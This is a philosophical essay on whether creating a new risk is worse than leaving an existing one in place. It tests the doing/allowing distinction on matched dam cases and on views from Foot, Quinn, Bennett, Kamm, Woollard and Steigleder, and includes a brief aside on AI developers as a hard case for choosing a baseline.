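# Creating a future risk and leaving an existing one: the difference in moral responsibility

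## Making a new hazard and leaving an old one

Moral philosophers have long disagreed about whether harming a person is worse than allowing the same harm to happen to them. A similar disagreement arises over risks that have not yet caused harm. Many people judge someone who creates a risk of death for others more harshly than someone who leaves in place an equal risk produced by another person or by nature. Environmental policy often seems to rest on that judgement. As Hourdequin pointed out in *Doing, Allowing, and Precaution* (2007), people generally think it worse to pollute the air with chemicals that trigger asthma attacks than to fail to clear away pollen and mould.

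Two invented cases make the judgement easier to examine. In the first, Leave, an old dam stands above a valley, and everyone who built it is dead. It has a 1 in 100 chance of failing within the next thirty years, and if it fails the flood will kill 1,000 people. A company that does not own the dam could repair it and remove the danger entirely, but declines. In the second, Build, the company puts up a new dam above a different valley, with the same chance of failing over the same thirty years and the same death toll if it fails. Repairing the old dam would cost the company exactly as much as giving up the new one. Each dam carries 10 expected deaths (1,000 multiplied by 1/100), meaning the average toll across many dams like it.

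Dam engineers calculate expected deaths per year. Under the Bureau of Reclamation's *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022), which cover 360 storage dams and dikes in the western United States, analysts multiply the yearly probability of each way a dam could fail by the number of people that failure would kill, then add up the results. For each of the two invented dams, the total is about a third of a death per year. Under the *Risk-Informed Decision Making Guidelines* (2016) of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, a US agency that supervises the safety of dams owned by others, a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 or more for the person most exposed is unacceptable except in extraordinary circumstances. A villager certain to be in the path of either flood faces more than three times that risk. Both dams are therefore far from safe, and someone can think Build is worse than Leave without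 thinking Leave is blameless.

Regulators ask more of new structures than of existing ones. FERC expects new dams to be safer because their builders can use current designs. A table in NS Energy, a trade publication, gives the Dutch criterion for loss of life as one in a million a year for new facilities and one in 100,000 for existing ones. Such a rule could reflect a moral view about creating danger, or the fact that it usually costs less to design safety in than to add it later. The dam cases hold the costs equal to test whether any difference remains when cost can't explain it.

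### Harm, hazard, risk and baseline

*Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations* (Unruh 2020) defends the view that a person is in a harmed condition when they suffer ill-being or lose well-being. Philosophers dispute the details but agree that drowning is a harm. A hazard is a state of affairs that may cause harm, however it arose, so both dams are hazards, and so is a loose boulder that no one has touched. Risk is the chance of harm, often multiplied by the size of the harm, as in the calculations above. A person imposes a risk when their action raises someone else's chance of harm.

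Whether an act raises or lowers a risk depends on the baseline, the situation with which one compares the act. Arithmetic alone can't determine which baseline to use. If the baseline is what would happen if the company did nothing, Build adds 10 expected deaths and Leave adds none. If the baseline is instead the safest thing the company could do, Leave also adds 10, because the repair would have reduced expected deaths to zero.

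The wording of a choice can change how people judge it, even when the outcomes are the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two treatment plans for a disease that threatened 600 lives. One group read that the first plan would save 200 people, while the second gave a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. In this group, 72% chose the first plan. Another group read about the same plans in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first plan. Kahneman and Tversky explain the difference by saying that people mind a loss more than they mind missing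 an equal gain. A sceptic could say that people judge the dams in the same way, seeing Build as a loss to the new valley and Leave as a gain that the old valley missed, and mistaking this difference in description for a moral one.

Frances Kamm, a philosopher who defends the moral difference, has two replies. The first is that the difference survives in cases where every possible victim faces a loss. This seems to be such a case, since a villager who drowns loses a life he already had, whichever valley he lived in. The second is that the right baseline is what would happen if the agent did not intervene, except where an outcome has more than one sufficient cause. Camilla Colombo objects that Kamm can be sure of this baseline only because she has already accepted a particular account of doing and allowing. The objection is fair, though Colombo thinks intuitions about ordinary cases may still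 be trustworthy.

Unruh distinguishes between making a difference to a harm and causally contributing to it. Build and Leave make the same difference, since each adds 10 expected deaths compared with what the company could have done instead. But if the new dam bursts, the wall the company built will be part of the chain of events that drowns the village, whereas if the old dam bursts, the company will only have failed to repair it. To do harm is to be connected to it as its agent, as when one pushes a boulder onto someone. To allow harm is to fail to prevent a harm that one could have prevented and did not produce. The doctrine of doing and allowing holds that doing harm is harder to justify than merely allowing an equal harm. Philosophers disagree about exactly where the line runs, but on any ordinary reading Build risks doing harm and Leave risks allowing it.

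### Four senses of responsibility

The sentence "the company is responsible for the flood" can mean that the company caused the flood, had a duty about it, deserves blame for it, or owes compensation for it. Some of these can be true when others are false.

On one standard account of causation, very roughly, one event caused another if the other would not have happened without it. If a householder stops watering the plants and they die, the failure to water them caused their death. By that test, the company in Leave would have caused the old dam's flood, and so would anybody else who could have paid for the repair and did not. Some philosophers therefore keep a narrower sense of "cause" for harms that people do, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds it unclear how to spell that sense out. So we cannot settle the dam cases just by saying that only the builder causes anything.

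A party can have a duty to reduce a risk it did not create. FERC expects a dam's owner to reduce the dam's risk, whoever built it, and does not consider the owner's finances except perhaps in the timing of the work. If the company in Leave had bought the old dam, it would have acquired that duty even though it had not built the dam. This is why the company in the example does not own it.

Blame depends heavily on what the agent knew and wanted. In a pair of cases from 1975, the philosopher James Rachels imagined Smith, who drowns his young cousin in the bathtub, and Jones, who arrives planning to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Most people struggle to see any moral difference between the two men, and Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Warren Quinn objected that the doctrine concerns how much it takes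 to justify an act, whereas blame for an unjustified act depends far more on motive and expected harm. He argued that the police need less justification than ordinary citizens to enter a home uninvited, yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse. Similarly, if neither dam company has a good reason for what it does, the two may deserve equal blame because the expected harm is the same, though Build may still have needed a better reason than the other company to justify its act.

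Someone can also be blamed before any flood happens. Simons, in *Negligence*, treats an action as negligent when it creates an unreasonable risk of injury. One of his examples, modelled on the mythical story of the Ford Pinto, is a carmaker that could strengthen the fuel tanks of 12.5 million cars for $11 each (about $137 million in all) and so prevent 180 deaths by burning, along with many serious injuries. Whether the carmaker may refuse depends on the chances of harm when it decided. Philosophers call this judging ex ante, as opposed to judging ex post, which goes by how things turned out. Judged ex post, a carmaker that happened to have no fires would not be to blame.

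Compensation, by contrast, normally requires a victim. Huber (1983), in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*, wrote that courts pay nothing to "the neighbors your dog doesn't bite". Each dam has a 99 in 100 chance of standing for the whole thirty years, and if it stands, a court has no injury to compensate. If a dam fails, survivors below the new one have an obvious company to sue, while those below the old one may have nobody to sue.

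### Consequences and constraints

Build and Leave have equal expected deaths and costs, so consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, consider neither morally worse. Defenders of constraints believe that certain kinds of act, above all killing, are morally prohibited even when they would have somewhat better results. They can therefore hold that Build needs more justification than Leave, even though it endangers no more people.

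How much harder is it to justify creating a risk than leaving one? *Doing, Allowing, and the State*, an essay that applies the distinction to governments, uses the case of a driver who can reach five drowning people only by running over one person lying in the road with a broken leg. Most people think the driver must not go on. If they are right, killing one person is worse than failing to save five. The dam cases require a much weaker constraint on doing harm, because when the tolls are equal, even a slight one counts against Build. One way to measure the constraint is to make the old dam deadlier until Leave seems as hard to justify as Build. For a consequentialist, that point is 10 expected deaths. Someone who applied the verdict about the driver directly would put it above 50, but only by making the large assumption that a bar on killing applies at full strength to a 1 in 100 chance of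 killing.

A natural objection to giving Build any such extra weight comes from *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?*, an essay first published on the blog Hands and Cities. It argues that the distinction between doing and allowing does not matter in the right way to the potential victims. A villager below either dam faces the same chance of the same death. *Doing, Allowing, and the State* makes a claim that could be used to answer this, which is that killing someone treats that person worse than letting them die. The people below the new dam could then complain that the company put them in danger, while those below the old one could complain only that it did not help. Opponents will reply that the claim that killing treats someone worse is the very one that needed an argument, and much of the dispute is about whether more can be said for it.

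### Features that usually come with building

People judge builders harshly partly because of things that often accompany building but are separate from the distinction between doing and allowing. One of these is intention. A driver can kill a pedestrian without noticing, let alone meaning to, and a person can deliberately let a child drown. The company in Build wants to sell electricity and would be delighted if its dam stood for ever. A company in Leave could hope for the flood because it would clear some land.

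Profit also fails to distinguish causing harm from allowing it, since a person may let a child drown to inherit the child's fortune. In the dam cases, one company earns the same amount that the other saves by not paying for the repair. Certainty does not distinguish them either. A poisoner who adds small doses to someone's meals may kill them even though the poison had a 20% chance of failing, while the only person able to water a plant guarantees its death by doing nothing. Both dams have the same 1 in 100 chance of failing, but readers may doubt the figure for the new dam because it has no track record, and they would then be comparing unequal risks.

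Ease of avoidance is harder to set aside. Refraining from killing is usually easier than rescuing, but some rescues take no effort, such as throwing a life preserver, and avoiding a killing can be hard. Someone whose light vehicle has lost its brakes may have to cling to a tree to keep it from hitting a pedestrian. Huber thought that beliefs about cost explained most of the gap he found in US law between old risks and new ones. Regulators had to show a significant danger before they could tighten standards for burning coal, but a nuclear plant needed a licence in advance, which they could refuse simply because nobody had shown the plant to be safe. Huber argued that Congress believed it cost less to shut out a unit of new risk than to remove a unit of old risk. He called this belief plainly wrong, because waiting years for a drug that other countries have already approved harms patients,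 even if few people notice.

The dam cases make the costs equal, so cost should give people no reason to judge Build more harshly. It may still influence them. A repair takes money out of an account, while not building a dam only forgoes a profit. If Kahneman and Tversky are right, people will feel the repair as the bigger sacrifice even when the sums match. That feeling could explain part of the intuition against Build.

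Another candidate comes from FERC, which lists how far a risk is imposed on people and how far they have accepted it among the factors that affect society's tolerance of that risk. Someone who bought a cheap house below the old dam, knowing its condition, is in a different position from someone who has a new dam built above him. We can remove this difference by assuming that no one in either valley chose the danger. Readers who still find Build worse, with all of this held equal, have some reason to think that the distinction between doing and allowing matters in itself, while those who no longer do have some reason to side with the consequentialist, at least about this pair of cases.

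### Why AI developers are a hard case

A company that trains a powerful AI model makes something new, as the company in Build does. It may also see itself as managing a danger that is coming anyway, because it believes a rival would soon train a similar model with less care. Suppose, in the dam case, that another firm will build on the new site next year if the company holds back. The company still adds 10 expected deaths compared with an empty valley, but compared with a valley that has the rival's dam in it, the company adds almost none and would save lives with a sturdier design. Whether or not the rival's plans excuse anything, they make it harder to say which baseline is right. It is also unclear when the maker of a machine counts as doing the harm that involves the machine. The philosopher Fiona Woollard, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports in its discussion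 of self-driving cars, thinks the answer for designers and users depends on several factors, including norms and conventions that people have yet to establish.

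## Doing harm and allowing harm

Most people would call a flood from the new dam something the company did, and a flood from the old one something it allowed, but it is harder to explain why. According to *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, a survey of attempts to do so, anyone who defends the doctrine must say what makes conduct a case of doing harm and show that this feature matters morally. Jonathan Bennett and Shelly Kagan, two of the doctrine's critics, doubt that any account can do both. They suspect that whatever distinguishes the two dams will turn out not to matter morally.

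### Where the line runs

The contemporary debate began in 1967 with the British philosopher Philippa Foot. Her later essay *Killing and Letting Die* starts from coroners' verdicts. A coroner who says what a person died of assumes that a single sequence of events led to the death. Lawyers discuss an exception, in which a man sets out into the desert with two enemies, one of whom has bored a hole in his water barrel while the other has filled it with brine. Where there is a single sequence, one can ask how a given person was related to it.

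Foot eventually distinguished four relations an agent can have to a harmful sequence of events, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. An agent initiates the sequence by starting it, as when someone poisons a drink. An agent sustains it by keeping it going when it would otherwise have stopped. *A Robust Defence of the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing* (Liu 2012) gives the example of adding petrol to a fire that is about to go out. An agent enables the sequence by removing a barrier that would have stopped it, and forbears to prevent it by not doing something that would have stopped it. Foot counted initiating and sustaining as doing harm and the other two as allowing it, though philosophers still disagree about how to classify enabling.

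Build is a case of initiating, because there was no reservoir above the second valley until the company made one. Leave is a case of forbearing to prevent. Small changes to Leave would produce the other relations. If the old reservoir were draining and the company pumped water back into it, the company would be sustaining the danger. If it tore down an embankment that sheltered the village, it would be enabling a flood. So the age of a hazard doesn't determine whether a company does harm or allows it, and a company that has built nothing can still do harm through a century-old dam.

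A person can do harm by failing to act, so asking whether anyone acted is not enough to distinguish doing harm from allowing it. In Foot's example, an actor who fails to turn up for a performance spoils the show rather than allowing it to spoil. *Doing and Allowing, Threats and Sequences* (2008) treats this as a very short sequence that the actor initiates by an omission. Similarly, nobody would say that a builder who leaves the spillway out of a new dam merely allowed the resulting flood.

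The timing of the harmful sequence raises another problem. Warren Quinn imagined a man who regularly refuels his elderly neighbour's furnace before it runs out. One day he rushes off to save some friends, and the neighbour dies. He has allowed the death, yet it seems odd to say that a deadly sequence was already under way when he left. The old dam may be similar, since the crack that brings it down might not open until years after the company has refused to repair it. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* therefore proposes that the distinction depends on whether the sequence is independent of the agent in the right way, whenever it starts. This can't mean causal independence, because the company could have prevented the flood, and Foot never spelled out what else it could mean.

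Quinn drew the line by asking whether the agent's most direct contribution to the harm was an action or an inaction. In Leave, the company's most direct contribution is its failure to repair the old dam, because whatever else it does while the dam weakens contributes to the flood only by explaining that failure. Bennett objected that this test assumes we already know which conduct counts as action, since pushing a boulder could also be described as failing to leave it where it was.

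Some philosophers have tried to avoid that problem by asking whether the harm would still occur if the agent had never existed. Without the company, the second valley would have no dam and the old dam would still be crumbling, so the test classifies both cases correctly. But it gets other cases wrong. In an example from Kagan, a king's younger son squanders his inheritance and starves when his brother, the new king, refuses him food. Had the elder brother never existed, the younger would have had the throne and plenty to eat, yet the new king clearly lets him die and does not kill him. The test also fails when a second killer would act if the first did not. Even where it gives the right answer, it can suggest a bad excuse. A company might reason that the flood is none of its business because the old dam would have burst even if the company had never existed. Bennett thought it plainly confused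 to treat failing to prevent something as having no part in it.

Bennett wanted a distinction that anyone could draw before making a moral judgement, but ordinary verbs such as "kill" don't provide one. He observed in *Morality and Consequences* (1980) that whether someone has killed a houseplant by not watering it depends largely on whose job the watering was. He proposed to survey all the ways the agent could have moved at the time. On this test, the harm happened because of what the agent did if only a small share of those movements would have led to it, and because of what the agent did not do if nearly all of them would have.

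Infinitely many possible movements would lead to a given outcome and infinitely many would not, so Bennett could not simply count them. Instead, he compared movements that are equally specific in speed and direction. If a man kicks a rock out of the path of a rolling vehicle and the vehicle then goes over a cliff, only a small fraction of the movements he could have made would have led to that outcome. For every kick that would move the rock, there is a similar kick that would just miss it, and he could also have made all the movements that are nothing like a kick. If a man could save the vehicle only by putting a rock in its way, most of the movements he could make would let it go over the cliff.

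Most of what a company could do in a given year would leave the second valley without a dam and the old dam unrepaired. Bennett's test therefore gives the usual verdict on both cases, if it can be extended from people's bodily movements to companies' actions. His treatment of chance has a stranger result. Suppose someone opens a gate at a railway crossing and so raises the chance that a train will hit a passer-by from zero to 10%. If the train kills the passer-by, Bennett would say that the death happened because of what the person at the gate did, but not that this person killed the passer-by. The company in Build raises the chance of a flood from zero to 1 in 100. By the same reasoning, if the flood came and 1,000 people drowned, the company would not have killed them, though few of their relatives would accept this.

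Quinn challenged Bennett's test with two cases about a man named Henry. In the first, if Henry stays still, dust will settle on an electric circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill, while any movement will prevent it. In the second, any movement will trip a motion detector and set off the explosion. Nearly all of Henry's options save Bill in the dust case and kill him in the detector case, so the test counts keeping still in the first as doing harm and waving an arm in the second as allowing it. Most people would say the opposite in both cases. They would also let Henry keep still in the dust case if he had to do so to save five other people, but would not let him move in the detector case for the same purpose.

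Bennett answered that people wrongly treat staying still as always a way of allowing, because it is so rarely the only way to bring about a result. Someone who finds himself sitting on another person's chest, and stays there until she suffocates, has surely done something to her. This answer helps with the dust case but not with the motion detector case, where Bennett still has to say that a man who blows up Bill by waving his arm does not do harm.

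Fiona Woollard returned to Foot's sequences and tried to specify when a person's behaviour is part of one. Blair (2015) explains in *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, a review of her book, that she takes a sequence to consist of substantial facts, which are facts about some change or addition to the world. Facts about what is the case are substantial, but facts about what is not the case usually aren't, unless they go against what people normally take for granted (a room with no oxygen in it) or concern a missing barrier that belonged to the victim. An agent does harm if a complete chain of substantial facts runs from their behaviour to the harm, and merely allows it if their behaviour was only a condition for the chain. For example, someone who pushes an occupied car down a slope and over a cliff does harm, while someone who could have put a rock in the car's path but didn't allows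 it, because the link between that person and the crash is the absence of a rock.

Leave is easily classed as allowing harm, since the company's only connection to the flood is a repair it never made. Build is harder to classify, because water escapes from a broken dam when there is no longer a wall to hold it, and that looks like an absence too. Blair raises the same worry with a pushed car that sets off a landslide, which washes away the rock that would have stopped the car. The pusher has plainly done harm, even though the causal chain includes the absence of the rock. Woollard replied that the resulting death would have depended on the push even if somebody else had moved the rock. Similarly, if saboteurs had breached the new dam, the flood would still have depended on the company having put a reservoir there.

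Blair's objection to the clause about what people take for granted is harder to meet. Suppose an army has for years used bombs that suck the oxygen out of the air. People in that war zone now expect suffocation, so the missing oxygen is no longer a substantial fact, and whoever sets off the next bomb seems only to allow the deaths. Conversely, if companies came to repair abandoned dams routinely, one that refused might count as doing harm, although neither the dam nor the refusal had changed. Custom is an awkward basis for the difference between killing and letting die, even though it may well affect what people owe each other.

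### Why the line might matter

Foot tied the distinction to rights. People have rights against interference and sometimes also rights to goods or services, and interfering with someone typically needs a stronger justification than not helping. In one of her cases, rescuers racing to save five people from the tide hear of another person in danger elsewhere and have to leave him. In a second case, he is trapped on the road ahead, and they can reach the five only by driving over him. Going on would save five and leave one dead in both cases, but Foot thought it was permissible only in the first. She didn't think it mattered that nobody wanted the death. A manufacturer may not knowingly expose one person to deadly fumes to make something that would save many. The same would apply to building a dam that was certain to drown someone, however many lives its electricity saved.

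Liu finds this incomplete, because Foot supports the priority of rights against interference mainly with intuitions about a few cases. Alastair Norcross has argued that people may think the right not to be poisoned is stronger than the right to food only because they already believe that killing is worse than letting die.

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, gave a deeper argument, based on what makes a person's body his own. If morality treated killing and letting die alike, the man on the road could object to the rescuers' driving over him only when he stood to lose more than others stood to gain. In those cases the balance of harm and benefit would already forbid it, so his objection would add nothing, and when five lives outweighed his he would have no say at all. Quinn concluded that his body would then belong to the community, which could use it however did the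 most good. A person's body is his own only if his say over it can override other people's greater needs. People's wishes conflict, so some must take priority, and Quinn thought that priority could coherently go only to rights against interference.

Frances Howard-Snyder replied to Quinn that other divisions of rights would serve just as well. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, she suggested putting children's rights ahead of adults' rights, or rights over the upper half of the body ahead of rights over the lower half. These divisions are plainly arbitrary, but she found nothing in Quinn's argument that made his own less arbitrary.

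Woollard tries to supply what is missing with the idea of imposition. Causal imposition occurs when a person sets off a chain of events that damages something belonging to someone else. What Woollard calls normative imposition occurs when morality requires someone to put what belongs to them at another's disposal. A car doesn't belong to its owner if anyone who needs it may drive it away, or if the owner has to check every morning whether somebody else needs it more. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Doing and Allowing Harm* explains that Woollard thinks the constraint on doing harm protects people from causal imposition, while the absence of an equally strong constraint on allowing harm protects them from normative imposition. Dividing rights by halves of the body would not give people either protection over everything that belongs to them.

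In Build, the villagers below the new dam can appeal to the protection against causal imposition, since the water would reach them through events that the company began. In Leave, the company can appeal only to the protection against normative imposition, and it has no body to protect, only money. Woollard's argument may therefore give a strong reason against Build but little justification for Leave. She also accepts that people must make substantial one-off sacrifices to save strangers when they are personally involved in an emergency, and smaller regular ones to meet continuing need. Paying for a single repair could fall under the first duty, though it is unclear whether a company that merely knows about somebody else's dam is personally involved.

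Liu offers a different explanation, which consequentialists could adopt. Killing someone and letting them die both destroy a life and end that person's authority over it. But killing also interferes unjustly with the victim's authority over himself, and Liu counts this as a further evil that a justification has to outweigh. Interference can be wrong even when it has no effect. For example, a neuroscientist who builds a device to control someone's mind, but miscalculates so that it doesn't work, has still done something objectionable. If a risk of death can also count as interference, building the new dam might wrong the villagers even if it stands for the whole thirty years. However, Liu's argument assumes that letting someone die involves no matching further evil. A drowning man might think that a bystander who ignores him also wrongs him, beyond the loss of his life.

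Frances Kamm distinguishes killing from letting die partly by what the victim loses. A person who is left to die loses only life that they would have had through the agent's help, while a person who is killed normally loses life that they would have had without it. Kamm thinks that people have a stronger claim against an agent to what they have independently of that agent's efforts. She adds that preventing a death through the agent's help interferes with the agent. Some killings share both of these features of letting die, and she considers them no worse than letting die.

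This bears on the complaint in *Shouldn’t it matter to the victim?* that the distinction does not matter to potential victims in the right way. On Kamm's view, villagers below the new dam could say that the company endangered years of life they already had without the company, whereas those below the old dam needed somebody's help to secure those years. A sceptic can answer that the years are worth the same to the villagers either way. Kamm's argument is about whom they can claim the years from, so it will not persuade someone who cares only about how much each villager loses.

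Samuel Scheffler defends the distinction between doing and allowing harm without relying on any particular account of how to draw it. He argues that people who hold themselves to moral requirements see themselves as agents who regulate their conduct according to reasons. Regulating one's conduct is something one does, so these people already accept a special responsibility for what they do. Scheffler then argues that moral requirements have to reflect this responsibility. If morality required people only to make the best use of every opportunity to affect the world, their agency would matter only for its results. But holding people to requirements involves thinking that they deserve blame when they fall short, and whether they deserve it doesn't depend on whether blaming them would have the best results.

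Scheffler's argument supports some distinction of this kind, but doesn't show how much more justification Build needs than Leave. A critic could also object that when the company in Leave considers the repair and turns it down, it is regulating its conduct too. It seems as answerable for that decision as the builder is for the decision to build.

### Testing the doctrine on matched cases

The best-known attack on the distinction between doing and allowing harm is Rachels's pair of cases, in which Smith drowns his young cousin in the bathtub and Jones watches his own cousin drown. Rachels reasoned that if the two men are equally bad, killing is no worse in itself than letting die. Some critics doubt that anyone can judge the two cases finely enough to support this conclusion. Trammell (cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*) argued that the men's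 malice is so overwhelming that it may hide a smaller moral difference between killing and letting die. Bennett agreed with Rachels's conclusion but distrusted this kind of example for the same reason.

Kamm thinks the difference shows up if we suppose that killing one of the men would bring the child back to life. She believes it would then be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones. Scott Hill argues that the cases don't match, because Jones could have chosen to kill the boy, while Smith never had the option of merely letting him die. Hill adds a third man, who finds his cousin already drowning and chooses to kill him anyway. Hill judges this man worse than both of the others, and thinks the best explanation is that killing is worse than letting die.

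Foot was willing to accept that Smith and Jones are equally bad. Jones had a positive duty to save the boy, both out of charity and because adults owe children special care. She saw no reason to think that breaking this duty was less bad than what Smith did. She expected the difference between doing and allowing harm to matter when something, such as the chance to save five other people, overrides the duty to help but not the duty not to interfere.

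Even if there is no moral difference between what Smith and Jones did, Rachels's general conclusion requires a further assumption. Kagan, who himself opposes the doctrine, called it the additive assumption and rejected it. It holds that each morally relevant factor makes its own positive or negative contribution, and that the status of an act is the sum. If that were right, a factor that made no difference in one pair of otherwise identical cases could make none in any other. But in some pairs killing seems far worse than letting die, and the same reasoning applied to those would show that the distinction always matters. Kagan also asked why the factors should be added at all. If they were multiplied, one factor could matter enormously in most cases and not at all where another was zero. Kamm defends a similar idea, that a property can have different moral effects in different contexts.

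Bennett disagreed, holding that a basic reason, one whose force doesn't come from the circumstances, must count in every case if it counts in any. He knew of philosophers who compared moral factors to chemical elements, which form compounds with properties that none of the elements has, but he had never seen the idea explained clearly enough to discuss. The burden of proof does seem to lie with those who say that the factors interact, though Foot's account of overridden duties partly meets it.

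Kagan's criticism also limits what Build and Leave can show. Judging Build worse when the costs, chances and tolls are equal is evidence that the distinction matters in that pair, but it doesn't by itself show that creating a danger is always harder to justify than leaving one.

### Does the distinction have any weight of its own?

Bennett thought his analysis settled the moral question. If the difference between doing and allowing harm comes down to how many of the agent's other options would have led to the same harm, it is "obviously without moral significance". Nobody deserves less blame for a disaster just because most of their other options would also have led to it.

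Bennett then extended the argument to killing and letting die. Saying that someone let a person die normally implies that they knew of the danger or had some responsibility for preventing it, which, if anything, makes their position worse. Killing differs from other ways of causing a death by action because no other agent intervenes and the death does not depend on a string of coincidences. Bennett argued that neither feature makes killing worse, since hiring a killer is no better than killing. He concluded that if doing is no worse than not doing, killing is no worse than letting die.

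Bennett attributed the contrary intuition to a difference in burden. An order to do something confines a person to a small part of what they could be doing, while an order not to do it rules out only that part. He compared this to the difference between being banished to Liechtenstein and being banished from it. Since Build and Leave are equally burdensome to avoid, he would have to treat them as morally equal.

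A defender can agree that the share of available movements doesn't matter morally and conclude that Bennett analysed the wrong distinction. Quinn's cases about Henry support this, because people's moral judgements about them follow the ordinary distinction rather than Bennett's. Woollard argues in *Doing/Allowing and the Deliberative Requirement* that even Bennett's version matters indirectly, because people can't consider every harmful consequence of their behaviour, so morality requires them to attend to those that some feature makes easy to notice. That could explain some of the difference in everyday life, but it doesn't obviously help with the dams, where both companies know about the danger.

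Bennett also used a comparison from Judith Jarvis Thomson. A surgeon may not kill one healthy person to provide organs for five others, yet most people think a bystander may switch a runaway trolley from a track where it would kill five people to one where it would kill one. In both cases, acting kills one person and not acting lets five die, so Bennett inferred that something other than the difference between doing and allowing harm could explain the verdict on the surgeon. Foot answered that the bystander only diverts a fatal sequence that is already under way. By the same principle, she wrote, a person may not start a flood to stop a fire, even if the fire would kill more people, but may divert a flood to an area where fewer people would drown. Thomson later decided that the bystander may not switch the trolley.

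Kamm has a reply that works even if a bystander may turn the trolley away from five people and toward one. In her case, there are five people on each track. If doing harm were no harder to justify than allowing it, the bystander should be indifferent between turning the trolley and leaving it alone, but it seems clear that the bystander must leave it. The death tolls are equal, as in the dam cases, so this verdict suggests that the distinction has some moral weight, even if saving four extra lives can outweigh it.

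All of these arguments rely on intuitions, which experiments give some reason to distrust. In Kahneman and Tversky's experiment, the majority preference between two treatment plans reversed when the wording changed from lives saved to deaths. People may therefore condemn doing harm more than allowing it only because they see the first as a loss and the second as a missed gain. Kamm replies that the difference survives when every victim faces a loss. In her example, a driver is taking five healthy people to hospital for anti-venom before a plague of poisonous snakes reaches town, and she will arrive in time only if she runs over a healthy person who is blocking the road. Death would be a loss for any of the six, yet it still seems wrong to kill the one. Camilla Colombo, who criticised another part of Kamm's reply, has since suggested that the distinction is a useful rule of thumb for identifying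 agents who are especially responsible for harm. She considers it reliable in standard cases and less so in unusual or underdescribed ones. The dam cases deliberately omit many details, so a very confident verdict on them deserves some suspicion.

Cushman and his co-authors reported in 2008 that people's moral appraisal of behaviour affects whether they classify it as doing or allowing. If people call a disaster a company's doing partly because they already blame the company, they can't then use that label to justify the blame. This is mostly not a problem in Build and Leave, because it is obvious who built which dam, but it could be in less clear cases.

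### What a defender can claim

The distinction between doing and allowing harm is best defended as a claim about justification. In Liu's version, justifying doing a harm requires a greater good than justifying allowing the same harm. Liu leaves open whether killing one person is harder to justify than letting five die, and none of the arguments from rights or agency quantifies the difference either.

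Suppose, for illustration, that a company could justify Leave by saving 11 lives in some other way, but would need to save 20 to justify Build. One company spends the repair money on a clinic that will save 15 people, so it may leave the old dam unrepaired. Another wants to build the new dam because its electricity will save 15 people, but that is too few to justify building it. If the first company instead funded no clinic and refused the repair because it hoped a flood would clear some land, both companies would be acting without justification. Most people would think the first company worse, even though the second is risking the kind of harm that is harder to justify, because the second meant well and fell only five lives short.

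## From harm to the risk of harm

Philosophers usually test the distinction between doing and allowing harm on cases where someone dies. Most hazards, probably including the dam in Build, never kill anyone. Anyone who thinks Build needs a better justification than Leave has to explain what is wrong with exposing people to a danger that will probably never harm them.

### Why a danger that passes still needs a reason

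One explanation is that a risk is itself a harm. The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein takes this view. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder, 2012) illustrates it with an airline that lets a full plane take off with defects that could make it crash in bad conditions. Every passenger is more likely to die, which on this view harms them even if the plane lands safely.

Stephen Perry had argued some years earlier that risks are not harms, because a risk figure mostly measures what people don't know. Suppose a chemical in the air at a workplace gives a serious lung disease to a quarter of the men who breathe it. If each man's body determines whether the chemical can affect him, a quarter of the men will fall ill and the rest were never in danger. The 25% figure describes the group, not any individual man. The new dam may be similar. If it can fail only because of a hidden flaw in the rock beneath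 it, that flaw either exists or doesn't when the company starts work, and the 1 in 100 figure reflects the engineers' ignorance. Perry later accepted that this account fits only some risks, because a chemical can also make people more prone to a disease that something else then triggers.

John Oberdiek agrees with Perry that risks are not harms, but thinks they can still violate rights because they reduce people's autonomy. He compares risks to traps. Someone with traps on three sides may never step into one, but has fewer safe ways to walk. In another example, every red car of a certain model explodes when used and no blue one does. A buyer has lost the option of safely driving a red one, whether or not anyone knows about the fault.

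Steigleder objects first that the workers whom the chemical can't affect have lost no safe option, yet their employer still needed a reason to expose them to it. Second, people often lose safe routes without having a complaint. Workmen who dig up a pavement force pedestrians to walk round the holes, which is acceptable as long as the holes are visible and fenced. A trap seems to be objectionable because of its danger, which is also why the loss of options matters. The first objection applies to the dam too. If the rock is sound, the villagers can sleep in the valley as safely as before, so Oberdiek would struggle to explain why the company owed them a justification.

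Steigleder starts from people's rights to life and health. If others have a duty not to infringe these rights, they can't be free to take any risk they like of infringing them. He imagines a man who picks up a pistol without knowing whether it is loaded, aims it at his companion and pulls the trigger. The pistol is empty, so someone who knew this could say that the companion was never in danger. The man still should not have done it, even if the companion was looking the other way, because he had to assume that the pistol might be loaded. Similarly, the company in Build needed a good reason even if its dam turns out to stand on perfect rock.

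### Everyday risks

If every increase in another person's risk violated that person's rights, nobody could drive a car. Steigleder tries to avoid this result with two principles. Everyone has a right that others not expose them to a risk of significant harm without sufficient reason, and everyone has a right, within limits, to do things that put others at risk. He gives priority to protecting the people at risk, because they are subject to the agent's choice, while the agent can decide whether to act.

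On this account, some risks are generally permissible because banning them would restrict people's freedom too much. Someone with a heavy cold need not avoid everyone until it clears, even though they may well pass it on. A woman may drink coffee over a borrowed book if she can afford to replace it, but not if it is a first edition that the author dedicated to the owner's grandfather. Even a risk of death can be permissible if the agent can control it well enough to be sufficiently sure that nobody will die, as Steigleder thinks attentive drivers can. He generally prohibits uncontrolled risks of serious harm and any risk that could kill very many people at once.

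Build falls under that prohibition. The company may build the dam only if the villagers give informed consent, the dam would protect a more urgent right, or building it is part of a social practice that leaves everyone it endangers better protected overall.

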